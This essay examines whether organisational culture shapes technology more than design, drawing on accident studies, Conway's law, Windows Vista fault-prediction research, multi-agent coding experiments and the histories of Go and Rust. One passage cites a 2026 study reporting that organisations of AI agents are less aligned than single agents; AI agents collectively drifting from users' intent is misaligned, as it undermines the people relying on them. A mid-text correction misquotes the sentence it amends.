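# Does organisational culture shape technology more than technical design does? The claim and what it implies for AI safety

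## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The claim is that the people and institutions that build and run a technology shape what it becomes, and how safe it is, more than its technical design does. Technical design means the choices built into the artefact itself, such as its parts, interfaces, code, materials or, for an AI system, its training method. Researchers who study accidents often hold some form of this view, and a few of them now apply it to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue from Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and other disasters that AI is a sociotechnical system like any other, meaning that we have to judge it together with the people, rules and organisations around it.

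If organisational culture shapes technology more than technical design does, research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) cannot make AI safe by itself. Perhaps the money for that research would also do more good if companies spent it on improving how they are run. These two conclusions need different premises.

### Three claims under one slogan

The weakest reading of the slogan is the imprint claim, that organisations leave marks on what they build. For example, a company website's menus often follow the company's departments rather than what visitors want to do, such as return a pair of shoes. Melvin Conway put the claim in general form in 1968, arguing that a system's structure copies the communication structure of the organisation that designed it (Conway's law). Hardly anyone denies that such marks exist, but whether they matter for safety is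 a separate issue.

The priority claim, which is much stronger, is that differences between organisations explain more about why some technologies fail and others don't than differences in technical design do.

The insufficiency claim, which concerns only safety, is that no technical design can secure safety by itself, because people still have to install it, maintain it, and act on its warnings, and they can fail at every step.

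Writers easily slip between the last two claims. Joshua Kroll, in The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, gives the example of a smoke detector, whose alarm is useful only where a building has an evacuation plan and a fire service that can respond. The example is a good argument for insufficiency. Kroll then goes further, writing that "It is not the safety features that make these systems safe", but the policies, cultures and programmes around them. The example doesn't support that. Suppose a town fits a detector in every house and fire deaths fall by half, while the fire brigade and the residents' habits stay the same. Technical design then explains the whole improvement, so the priority claim is false of this town. The insufficiency claim is still true, because a detector can't protect residents who have removed its battery.

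Conversely, organisational differences might explain nearly all the accidents in an industry even though an inherently safe design exists and has not been adopted.

When safety needs both a working device and a competent organisation, there is no general answer to which matters more. Suppose that in a fire, a detector gives warning in time with probability *d*, people who are warned get out with probability *e*, and nobody escapes unwarned. The chance of escape is then *d* × *e*. If *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5, that chance is 0.45. Perfect detectors would raise it only to 0.5, whereas perfect fire drills would raise it to 0.9. If the two starting values were reversed, perfect detectors would help more. A claim that organisation matters more than design therefore needs to state which population it covers. Organisation will tend to explain most of the remaining differences in safety among companies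 that use similar designs, while design will tend to explain most of them among companies that are run alike.

Kroll and colleagues mostly argue only that technical work is insufficient. They say checking components is necessary but not enough, and they consider a design that removes a hazard altogether better than any procedure for controlling it. Someone who thought organisation mattered more than design would be unlikely to rank them that way.

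### Structure, culture and incentives

"Culture" in the slogan runs together three things that can vary separately.

Organisational structure is who reports to whom, who works with whom, and who has authority to decide. One hazard that Kroll and colleagues find at AI companies is a safety review without the power to veto a release. This would be a weakness even if every employee cared deeply about safety.

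Organisational culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions by which members judge what is normal, urgent or acceptable. Safety culture is the part that governs how the organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. The chief operating officer of Meta, which runs Facebook, named her conference room "Only Good News". The name did not forbid bad news, but people learn from a name like that what to bring up in meetings.

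Incentives are the rewards and pressures, including competition, that act on an organisation or its members whatever the culture. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many of the safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner, and fatal accidents followed.

Culture and incentives are hard to separate in real cases. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bond portfolio. In response, the department changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and it collapsed. Kroll and colleagues classify this as an example of a culture that rejects bad news, but they also blame incentives to pursue short-term profit. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, because new leadership might fix a bad culture but would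 still face the same profit incentive.

The three explanations also predict different patterns of failure. If competition is the cause, companies with quite different cultures should fail in similar ways. If culture is the cause, failures should be concentrated in some companies and rare among their competitors. If organisational structure is the cause, moving one reporting line or granting one veto should change the results even when the staff and their beliefs stay the same.

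Culture is probably the hardest of the three to change on purpose. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning against treating it like an operating system that someone can install. So even when a diagnosis of bad culture is correct, managers may be able to do little about it directly, and they may get further by changing who can stop a launch.

### What shapes what: the rival views

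The best-known case for the technical side comes from Alvin Weinberg, a long-serving director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the term "technological fix" to Weinberg in 1965. The term means a technical change that solves a problem without first changing how people behave.

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are harder to solve than technological ones because more people have to change their minds. A social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, so solving it means persuading many of them. A technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Similarly, an intra-uterine device requires motivation only once, whereas the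 contraceptive pill requires it every day, and one lapse can undo a month of use. Weinberg also cited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's observation that a safer car will cut traffic deaths more quickly, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach people to drive carefully.

Kroll and colleagues also take their title from Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, but draw nearly the opposite lesson, that car safety had no single cause and so no single solution, only interlocking responsibilities across society. Both readings seem fair to me, though too simple as slogans, because they answer different questions. Seat belts and padded dashboards affect what happens to a body in a crash, but whether manufacturers fit them depends on organisation and law. Weinberg counted the industry's adoption of the safer car as part of the fix.

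He also conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He credited the hydrogen bomb with bringing a kind of peace, because it made large-scale war irrational, but in the same article he called that peace unstable. He wrote that putting a fix into effect takes social action and that "Technology will never replace social engineering", though it can widen the options and buy time. The most famous advocate of the technological fix thus accepted the insufficiency claim but rejected the priority claim for many problems.

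In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that influence can run the other way, from technology to organisation. In his view, some technologies require particular social arrangements, or at least fit some arrangements much better than others. His plainest case is the atomic bomb, which a state has to guard with a strict, centralised chain of command, however democratic the state may be elsewhere. A correlation between a kind of organisation and a kind of technology therefore doesn't show that the organisation came first, because the technology may have shaped the organisation. His argument is difficult to apply because it is hard to tell a real requirement from a managers' preference when people who like hierarchy are apt to say that the technology requires it.

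The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker objected to Weinberg and Winner's shared assumption that an artefact has a settled character before society acts on it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they used the bicycle as their example. They began with "relevant social groups", each made up of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact, and argued that a feature is a problem only if it is a problem for some such group. The high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, was therefore a different machine to different groups. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in a handbook of the philosophy of technology, calls it the Unsafe machine for women, because it caught the skirt and threw the rider, and the Macho machine for young men "of means and nerve", who could use it to impress a lady.

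Pinch and Bijker say that arguments over a design end when the groups concerned come to regard the problem as solved, which they call closure. Supporters of the air tyre first offered it as a cure for vibration, but this convinced neither sporting cyclists nor the general public. The tyre then proved so fast in races that before long no serious racer would use anything else, and both groups accepted it as a solution to the problem of how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker insist that this outcome was not necessary, since one could deny that speed is what matters most in a bicycle, or that a race track is a fair test of speed.

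I would put the limit of the argument elsewhere than its critics usually do.

The groups chose the test but not its result. Air tyres were faster, and the Ordinary threw its riders from the same height, regardless of what the groups thought. The groups were also mostly users, racers and bystanders, so the bicycle case provides little evidence about the organisations that make things. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, try to fill that gap with concepts from organisational sociology and political economy.

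A fourth view is that influence runs in both directions. Rosen (2002) notes that sociologists and historians often speak of a "seamless web" in which technology, economics, politics and culture develop together. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* gives the example of the mountain bike, itself a social product, which pushed the cycle industry from mass production of standard models towards more flexible manufacture. Over decades, this view is probably the most accurate of the four, but it is also the hardest to refute because almost any history will fit it.

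### Two comparisons that test the claim

Mutual shaping over decades doesn't prevent anyone from asking what happens over a few years when one side changes and the other stays put.

The priority claim can be tested by holding the design fixed and varying the organisation, or by doing the reverse. For the first test, suppose two airlines fly the same type of aircraft on similar routes in similar weather. If one has far more accidents, the aircraft's design cannot explain the difference, and the gap supports the claim. For the second, suppose a company replaces one component or one programming language while keeping the same staff, managers and deadlines, and counts the faults before and after. A large drop in faults would be evidence against the claim.

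Neither comparison is ever perfectly controlled. Boeing argued to regulators that its new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was enough evidence for the MAX-8. But the two designs were not the same. The MAX-8 version had key differences, which nobody communicated to the pilots. In comparisons within a single company, managers may adopt a safer design because they have begun to worry about safety, in which case they have probably changed other things in the same year.

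The insufficiency claim needs a different kind of test. To refute it, one would need a design that stays safe even when a careless or reckless organisation uses it. A design change that removes nine in ten faults does not refute the claim, because someone still has to keep the change in place and deal with the remaining faults.

### Hindsight and famous failures

Much of the evidence for the slogan comes from studies of disasters rather than from either comparison, and researchers chose those cases because they had ended badly.

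Kroll and colleagues find rushed work, suppressed bad news and poor perception of risk behind one catastrophe after another. They also write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, those preconditions are weak predictors of disaster. Suppose nine in ten organisations that suffered a catastrophe had been rushing. If nine in ten of those that avoided catastrophe were rushing too, knowing that a company rushes doesn't help us judge its risk. Rushing is informative only if it was less common among the organisations that avoided catastrophe, and we can't learn how common it was among them by studying only failures.

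One of their examples has something like a comparison group. By their account, the only submarine lost among those covered by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for assuring the quality of hull work, was the *Scorpion*, which the Navy had returned to service after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul. This loss can be compared with the submarines that survived, which makes it better evidence than a lone catastrophe, but it is still a single case.

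Hindsight can also distort the evidence. Pinch and Bijker describe how, in hindsight, the history of the bicycle becomes a line of successful steps with a few comical side-branches. In the 1880s those side-branches were serious rivals. Some of them sold, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which now looks like a vital step, failed commercially. Accident histories can be distorted in the same way. After an explosion, the memo that warned of it looks like a clear signal that only a dysfunctional organisation could ignore, but nobody collects the memos that warned of explosions that never happened. Diane Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance" is the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Accounts of it are especially prone to this distortion because many accepted departures never lead to a disaster.

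Famous failures are better evidence for some of the three claims than for others. A single accident in which every component worked as its designers intended is enough to show that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system, even if the accident was chosen because it is famous. The priority claim is about proportions, so testing it also requires cases of organisations that rushed and ignored internal memos but had no accident.

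---

*Correction: two sentences above need replacing. In the paragraph on Nader, "Both readings seem fair to me-too-simple slogans on either side, because they answer different questions" should read "Both readings are fair, because they answer different questions." The sentence beginning "I would put the limit of the argument" should be deleted.*

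## Windows Vista: the organisation chart as a predictor of software faults

Windows Vista, Microsoft's successor to Windows XP, is better evidence than a famous disaster because researchers could examine both the parts that failed often and those that hardly ever failed. Drawing on an idea that was then forty years old, they combined Microsoft's personnel records with the record of who had edited which code. They then tested whether the way the company had staffed a part of Vista predicted how often that part failed after release.

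### Conway's argument

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, described how people design a system too large for one person. They settle on a rough idea of the system, form groups, and give each group a part. Each assignment narrows what the group can consider. Some designs become impossible because the people who would have to work them out together have no channel for communicating. Conway concluded that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased".

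He then drew the system as a graph, with dots for the parts and lines for the interfaces, the agreed connections through which parts work together. If a line joins two parts, the groups that designed them must have talked to agree on the interface; without a line, they had nothing to negotiate. A map of who talks to whom will therefore have the same form as a map of what connects to what, except that several parts designed by one group become a single dot on the organisation's map. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves connections in this way a homomorphism.

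In Conway's best-known example, a contract research organisation had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. After estimates of difficulty and time, it assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

This is weak evidence. If COBOL got more people because it looked harder, a harder translation might have needed more phases whoever wrote it. In Conway's own list of the stages of design, designers also choose a preliminary concept of the system before they divide up the work. That concept shapes the organisation, which then constrains the rest of the design, so a match between organisation and design at the end doesn't show which shaped the other more. Groups whose parts don't connect may also talk to each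 other, for example because they eat lunch together.

The *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because, in Conway's words, he "had not proved my thesis". He later replied that the rejection reflected notions of proof more than the paper itself. The editors' objection was reasonable. Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks, and he concedes in a note to the paper that the claim "may be trivial", depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If any shared assumption counts, then every working interface is evidence that its makers negotiated, and no product could ever refute the law.

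Conway's argument about size is less trivial. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for eight people and 4,950 for a hundred. Large organisations therefore have to restrict who talks to whom, and the more they restrict talk to the chain of command, the more their products resemble their organisation charts. Conway thought this was also why large systems tend to fall apart during development. Managers who miss a deadline without using everyone available get the blame, so they add people. Communication then breaks up, and the system breaks up along the same lines. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, stresses that an organisation's structure limits even the designs its members can contemplate.

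This leads to the testable prediction that software will fail more often when many people from many departments have worked on it than when it has a few closely connected authors.

### Eight measures of one file

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested the claim on 3,404 of Vista's binaries, which are files of machine code such as programs and shared libraries. These were built from more than 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers. The researchers used Microsoft's personnel software to find who reported to whom, and its version control system, which logs every change to the code, to find who had edited what. They also had the number of failures for each binary in the six months after release.

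The researchers explain their eight measures with an invented example, a file called A.dll at a company of 100 people in three departments. Thirty-two engineers made 250 edits to the file, and the three departments accounted for 200, 40 and 10 of them. One manager's staff made 190 of the edits, or 76%, just over the 75% at which the researchers treat a manager as the file's owner.

| What the measure counts | A.dll | What should mean more failures |
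|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the file and still work at the company | 32 | A higher number |
| Engineers who edited the file and have left | 0 | A higher number |
| Edits | 250 | A higher number |
| How far down the hierarchy the file's owner sits | Two levels below a department head | An owner nearer the top |
| The owner's staff as a share of the department | 7 of 30 (23%) | A larger share |
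| Edits from the owner's department | 200 of 250 (80%) | A smaller share |
| Editors who report to the owner | 5 of 32 (16%) | A smaller share |
| Departments that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | A higher number |

A.dll would look healthy if judged only by ownership, since one small team did most of the work, but worrying if judged by headcount, since its 32 editors form 496 possible pairs. Nagappan and colleagues chose several measures so that each could offset errors in the others. For example, one very productive engineer can make a file's ownership look more concentrated than it is.

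### How well the measures predicted failure

The researchers fed the eight numbers into a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₈*x*₈))

Here *x*₁ to *x*₈ are a file's eight measures, and the method picks the constant *c* and the weights *a*₁ to *a*₈ that best fit the data. The model flagged a file as failure-prone if *p* was above 0.5. To check these predictions, the researchers counted a file as truly failure-prone if its number of failures was at or above a statistical threshold. They fitted the weights on a random two thirds of the files (2,268), tested them on the remaining 1,136, and repeated the procedure with 50 different random splits.

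Precision is the share of flagged files that were failure-prone. Recall is the share of failure-prone files that the model flagged. A model can get high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, or high recall by flagging nearly everything, so it has to do well on both. For comparison, Nagappan and colleagues built models from five kinds of measure that earlier researchers had used. Code churn is how much and how often engineers changed the code, and test coverage is how much of the code the tests ran. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

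| Model built from | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 failure-prone files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 13 |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% | 22 |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 17 |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% | 24 |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% | 11 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 22 |

Out of every 100 failure-prone files, the organisational model missed 16, the churn model missed 20 and the complexity model missed 34. The test coverage model raised slightly fewer false alarms than the churn and complexity models but missed almost half of the failure-prone files. The organisational model used only data on who had edited the code and whom they reported to, yet it identified the failure-prone files better than models based on detailed measurements of the code.

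The 86% figure is harder to judge in absolute terms, because the researchers don't report what share of Vista's files counted as failure-prone. If it was 70%, flagging every file would give 70% precision and perfect recall. This doesn't affect the ranking of the models, since they all used the same files.

### What the prediction can and can't show

All eight measures describe organisational structure or activity, not what engineers thought was urgent or acceptable. Nagappan and colleagues write that people in one department share a common culture, but they say this to justify choosing a measure and have no separate data on culture. Vista is also poorly suited to studying the effects of culture, because one company built all of it for one release date. Any distinctive habits and incentives at Microsoft applied to nearly every file, so they can't explain much of why some files failed more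 than others.

The same goes for much of the technical design. Vista's files were built with one company's tools and mostly from similar kinds of code, so there were few explanations other than organisation for the differences between them. Rewriting all of Vista in another programming language might have prevented far more failures than any reorganisation of the engineers, but a comparison among Vista's files could not have shown this.

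The comparison between the models is also flawed. Edit frequency, the third of the eight organisational measures, is the number of times engineers edited the file, and it is also one of the three measures in the code churn model. The organisational model therefore had part of the churn model's information plus seven other measures. Nagappan and colleagues report only the separate models. A single model with all the measures would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the reporting lines still improved the predictions once churn and complexity were included.

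Organisational structure could also predict failures without causing them, because some files are harder to get right than others. A file that has to work with hundreds of kinds of printer will break often whoever writes it, and it will also draw in engineers from several departments because no single team knows enough. To rule out this explanation, Microsoft would have had to assign some files to a single team at random and leave others spread across departments. Managers can decide where to send testers without that experiment, but they would need it to know whether redrawing the organisation chart would reduce failures.

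The pattern doesn't seem limited to Vista. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Wilson, 2011) presents a later study of Vista and Windows 7, in which failures were again related to the number of inexperienced contributors to a file and the share of the work done by its main owner. However, both products come from the same company.

### Distance mattered less than headcount

If failures come from poor communication, physical distance should cause them too, since an engineer in Hyderabad can't step into an office in Redmond to ask a question. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird et al., 2009) looked for this effect in Vista, whose developers worked in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. The study counted a file as distributed if at least a quarter of the changes to it came from outside its owner's location.

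Distributed files had 9.2% more failures on average, but they also tended to have more developers. When Bird and colleagues compared files with equal numbers of developers, the difference became negligible. Location alone explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in failures, while location and the number of developers together explained 33%. The researchers also checked whether managers had been sending only the easy files abroad, and found that distributed and local files hardly differed in complexity, churn or dependencies.

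Bird and colleagues offer an explanation that fits Conway's argument quite well. At Microsoft, engineers on different continents often had the same direct manager. Experienced staff had moved from Redmond to India early in the project, and the sites took turns working odd hours for conference calls. People who worked far apart could therefore be close in the organisation. The researchers say they haven't shown that any of these practices caused the result. They conclude that a compact organisation spread over the globe would do better than a scattered one in a single city, but they base this on their study and the earlier one together, and neither compares two such projects.

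The 33% also raises a doubt about the Vista study, because it suggests that headcount alone may account for much of the organisational model's predictive power. A file's difficulty would inflate headcount more easily than any of the other measures. The statistical checks that Nagappan and colleagues ran gave them reason to keep all eight measures, so the reporting lines probably add something, though it isn't clear how much.

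### Do products mirror organisations elsewhere?

The Vista studies examined faults, but Conway's law is about how software is structured. Management researchers have tested the law directly, calling it the mirroring hypothesis. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (2012), compared pairs of software products that do the same kind of job, one written by a tightly knit commercial organisation and the other by a loose open-source community. In every pair, the open-source product was significantly more modular, meaning that its parts depended less on one another.

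Matching products by function removes one objection to the compiler example, because neither product in a pair had a plainly harder task. It doesn't settle whether the organisation shaped the design or the reverse. Volunteers can contribute only to software they can understand one piece at a time, so a modular design may be what makes a loose community possible. This is the kind of influence from technology to organisation that Langdon Winner had in mind.

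Colfer and Baldwin's 2016 review, *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, covers a much wider range of industries. It found that mirroring is common inside firms but has exceptions, above all in open collaborative projects, where people with no common employer and little personal contact work on parts that depend heavily on one another. They can do this because everybody can see the whole product and test changes against it. It seems that people can sometimes work out an interface from the shared product, without the conversation Conway assumed was necessary.

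Grewe (2025), in *A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures*, found a strong statistical link between the modularity of software and the modularity of the network of people who wrote it. But this finding has an old measurement problem, because Grewe counts two people as connected when both have recently changed the same code. If the code consists of separate modules, fewer people will change the same code, and the network will look modular even if they all work in one room and talk constantly. Grewe also associates a high concentration of expertise with lower architectural quality, whereas in Vista concentrated ownership went with fewer failures. Both findings can be true, since good architecture and few failures are different outcomes, but together they give managers no simple rule about how far to concentrate the work.

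### When AI agents write the code

Nobody could have rebuilt Vista with the same engineers under a different organisation chart, but researchers can now run a similar experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. They can give identical copies of one model different roles and communication channels.

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) is the most direct test of Conway's mechanism. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, each wrote half of the functions in a small piece of software. They couldn't communicate, and neither could see the code that set up the data they had to share. Chacón Sartori told one copy to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by name. A program then pasted the two halves together and ran the tests. The experiment covered 51 tasks, with written specifications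 that ranged from full descriptions with examples to just the names of the functions and their inputs.

With full specifications, the paired agents' code passed 58% of the tests, against 89% for a single agent. With minimal specifications, the paired agents' code passed 25% and the single agent's 56%. Better documents helped both arrangements, but the gap of about 30 percentage points barely changed. The experiment's design exaggerates that gap, since the paired agents had instructions to disagree and the single agent could see the set-up code. In a further experiment, Chacón Sartori separated two causes of the gap, attributing 11 points to the hidden information and 16 to the difficulty of writing compatible code without shared decisions.

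Chacón Sartori also tried to repair the software by giving the two incompatible halves to a third agent to merge. A list of the conflicts between them didn't help, but the full specification brought the pass rate back to 89%. A single agent does about as well by writing everything itself, and the merging agent may have more or less done the same. Either way, the experiment supports Conway's premise that separately made parts fit only if their makers share decisions. It doesn't test whether the finished software has the same structure as the team.

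*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer to that. It keeps the underlying model the same and changes only the arrangement around it, for example by adding an analyst that plans, a tester that criticises and a debugger that repairs. The arrangement affected all five measures of code complexity for both models studied. Difficulty can't explain this effect of organisation on the product, because every arrangement was given the same problems. However, these were short exercises from a standard programming test, which are much smaller and simpler than an operating system.

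Arrangements can also differ in what their members expect of each other. Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, compared 12 ways of organising agents for software design in 520 runs. One version scored highest, with 4.64 out of 5, because its reviewers were instructed to demand rewrites and refuse patches. That instruction is closer to a norm than to a reporting line. Having one model write and a different model review came second, with 4.61. AI models did all the scoring, and their scores differed sharply on how much one of the other arrangements helped, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence.

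In most such experiments, the researchers decide in advance which agents may talk to which. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) leaves every channel open and measures the network that forms, as any study of mirroring among agents that organise themselves would have to do. It also cites research on code-writing teams that traced three quarters of the failures examined to the boundary between the planning agent and the coding agent, where Conway would also have looked for trouble.

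Some writers already assume the law holds in this new setting. *Arbiter*, a 2026 paper on the standing instructions that companies give their coding agents, found that parts of the instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code contradicted each other. It calls this Conway's law in a new medium and likens the text to the work of separate teams that never tested their additions together. This explanation may be right, but one forgetful author could have produced the same contradictions. To support the law, the researchers would need to know who wrote which part.

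*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) extends the comparison from code quality to alignment, and its title states the result. Its software organisation consisted of agents acting as engineer and code reviewer. If the finding holds up, training a single model to pursue what its users intend doesn't guarantee that a group of such models will do so.

People remain in these organisations too, and agents may change which part of the structure matters. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, argue that a company can copy agents at will, but not the people with authority to accept the risk of a change. In their example, an online shop splits its order status "cancelled" in two, so that unpaid orders that lapse become "expired". One agent updates the shop's servers and another the customers' software. If the two work from different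 versions of the definition, each can do its job correctly and the shop will still mishandle orders. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after an order has expired.

Wang and Liu therefore classify organisations by how many independent parties must accept a change before it goes live. Their scheme is still theoretical, and they leave testing it to later studies. The Vista researchers counted the people who had edited each file. A similar study of software edited mostly by agents would also need to record who could have refused each change.

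## Go and Rust: programming languages that reflect their creators

The Vista studies had no data on what Microsoft's engineers thought was important. Programming languages are a better place to look for the influence of such beliefs, because their designers have to choose between things that everyone wants, and some have written down the reasons for their choices. Go began at Google in 2007, and Rust began in 2006 as the hobby of an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Both sets of designers wanted an alternative to C++, then a standard language for large, fast programs, but they produced very different languages.

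### What a language designer decides

Language designers decide what programmers may write, which mistakes the compiler catches before a program runs, and how a program does several things at once. They also decide what to build into the language and what to leave to libraries (collections of reusable code).

These choices usually involve trade-offs. For example, a program that displays a photograph needs memory to hold it, and should release that memory when the user closes the picture. In C and C++, programmers generally have to arrange this themselves, which makes for fast programs but is easy to get wrong. Go's designers chose a garbage collector, a part of the running program that finds memory no longer in use and reclaims it. Programmers have less to think about, but the collector takes up time and can pause the program at a bad moment. Rust's compiler works out in advance when the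 program will be done with each piece of memory. No collector has to run in the background, but programmers must follow strict rules about which part of the program owns each piece.

All three methods work, so people with different priorities could reasonably choose differently.

### Go and Google's code

Russ Cox, who later led the Go team, told Golang Weekly that Robert Griesemer, Rob Pike and Ken Thompson started designing Go in late 2007. In *Go at Google*, Pike (2012) presented Go as a solution to Google's problems, not as research into language design.

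Thousands of Google engineers shared one code tree of many millions of lines and wrote most of the servers in C++. A C++ file that uses code from elsewhere first copies in a "header" that describes that code, and headers copy in further headers. In 2007, Google's engineers measured the effect on one large program. Its roughly 2,000 files totalled 4.2 megabytes, but the compiler had to read more than 8 gigabytes, about 2,000 bytes for every byte of source. Building the program took 45 minutes, even with the work spread over many machines.

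Go's designers dealt with this in the rules of the language. Each file must list the packages it uses, and a program won't compile if a list includes an unused package, so the lists stay accurate. When the compiler finishes a package, it writes a summary of everything needed to compile the packages that use it. If package A uses B, and B uses C, the compiler can compile A by reading only B's summary. When Pike's team measured a large Go program at Google, the compiler read about 40 bytes per byte of source, a fiftieth of the C++ figure.

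Google's shared codebase also helps explain gofmt, a tool that formats all Go code in a single style. Google runs it as a check before new code enters the codebase, which ends arguments about formatting. Uniform formatting also made it practical to rewrite code automatically. After changing how programs access a widely used data format, the team ran a similar tool over all of Google's Go code, so it had only one version to maintain. Pike thought such sweeping changes to C++ or Java libraries were almost infeasible at Google's scale.

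Go also has few features. It has 25 keywords, compared with 84 in the 2011 version of C++. It has no inheritance, which defines one kind of object as a variation on another. It also has no conventional exceptions, which interrupt the normal flow of a program when an error occurs and transfer control to code elsewhere that handles it. Pike explained that Google's programmers were early in their careers and mostly knew languages like C, so a radical language would have taken them too long to learn. He also complained that each programmer uses a different subset of a larger language.

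The evidence that Google shaped Go is strongest for fast compilation, where Pike gives a measured problem, a mechanism and a measured improvement. But this reflects Google's size more than its culture, since any company with that much C++ would have wanted faster builds. Google's view of its programmers is closer to culture, but the argument that it shaped Go is weaker. Google had those same programmers working in C++, so it evidently tolerated complicated languages. Go is probably small more because a few designers would not tolerate that complexity than because of how Google saw its programmers.

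Those designers brought many of their ideas from elsewhere. Pike had worked at Bell Labs, where, according to InfoQ's *Rob Pike on Google Go*, he was the architect of the Plan 9 operating system. The designers of Plan 9's libraries had already made compilation much faster by forbidding headers to include other headers. Go's way of running tasks side by side and having them pass messages to each other also came from older languages. Changkun Ou's notes on Go's history record that Pike gave a talk at Google on one of these languages, Newsqueak, in May 2007, a few months before work on Go began. Cox, who spent time at Bell Labs as a student, remembered that knowing how to put a language together was "just part of the culture" there, so if a culture shaped Go, it was partly that of Bell Labs.

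Generics are the hardest feature of Go to trace to Google. They let a programmer write one function, such as a sorting routine, that works on numbers, names or dates. Go had been public since November 2009 but gained generics only in March 2022, when The Go Team's *Go 1.18 is released!* (2022) described them as the feature users had requested most often. The designers may have needed that long to find a version they liked, as the Go Team wrote that the design of parts of the release had begun more than a decade earlier. Google's taste for simplicity could also explain the delay, but Pike gives no reason in his talk for leaving generics out. If simplicity can explain both twelve years without generics and their eventual arrival, it could explain their arrival on any other date equally well.

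### The Rust its founder wanted

Rust's history makes it possible to separate its creator's values from those of the group that took over. Graydon Hoare started the language, and Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009. He stepped down as technical lead in 2013, two years before version 1.0, according to the short online biography *Graydon Hoare*. Slashdot's *Rust Creator Graydon Hoare Says Current Software Development Practices Terrify Him* quotes him as saying that he made a prototype and then "my employer threw millions of dollars at it".

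Hoare (2023), in *The Rust I Wanted Had No Future*, went through the language feature by feature, explaining what he would have done with the final say. These are some of the differences:

| Decision | What Hoare wanted | What Rust got |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and loops | Built into the compiler | Defined in libraries |
| Code in separate packages | Fixed entry points between packages | Code copied across packages, which speeds up programs but slows compilation |
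| Many tasks at once | Lightweight tasks managed by the language, as in Go | Functions that programmers mark as able to pause |
| References, which give access to data without owning it | Only for passing data to a function | Programmers can also store and return them, but sometimes have to spell out how long they last |
| Whole numbers that grow too large | Switch automatically to a bigger format | Stop the program or wrap round to a wrong value |
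| Types the compiler works out for itself | Only within one statement | Much more complex inference |
| Grammar | Easy for tools to read | Hard to read and to format automatically |

Hoare describes four ways he lost design decisions, and only one was mainly a clash of opinion, in which somebody argued for another design with more passion, persistence or social influence. In other cases, the team added a colleague's prototype on trial and never found time to revisit it, or LLVM, the existing compiler toolkit on which the team built Rust, couldn't support what he wanted. The team also sometimes removed a half-working feature and shipped nothing in its place, leaving others to fill the gap later. Error handling in version 1.0 was, in his words, "basically a void". Deadlines and LLVM's limits therefore shaped Rust, as well as people's values.

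The disagreements still follow a pattern. Hoare would have given up speed and expressiveness to keep the language simple, and he guesses that his Rust would have run about as fast as Ada or Pascal. The project settled on beating C++ at performance, a goal that is closer to an incentive than to a shared habit. It also attracted what he calls "a lot of type-system people", who thought complex types were good or at least excusable. Hoare lost completely on libraries. He had wanted the language to keep many features out of library code altogether, but Rust Blog's *What do people love about Rust?* (2025) lists users' freedom to build their own libraries and abstractions among the language's most important virtues.

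Rust's change of leadership is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of either language, because the project stayed the same while the people making the decisions changed. If Hoare had stayed in charge, Rust would probably have been more like Go, with a simpler grammar and similar lightweight tasks. But nobody built that language, and the account of it is Hoare's own recollection years later. The account isn't self-serving, though, since he thinks his version would have been unpopular.

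Rust thus mostly does not reflect its creator if we count Hoare as the creator, but it may reflect the staff and volunteers who joined him. It is harder to say whether it reflects Mozilla, because Hoare doesn't report which side, if any, Mozilla's managers took in these arguments.

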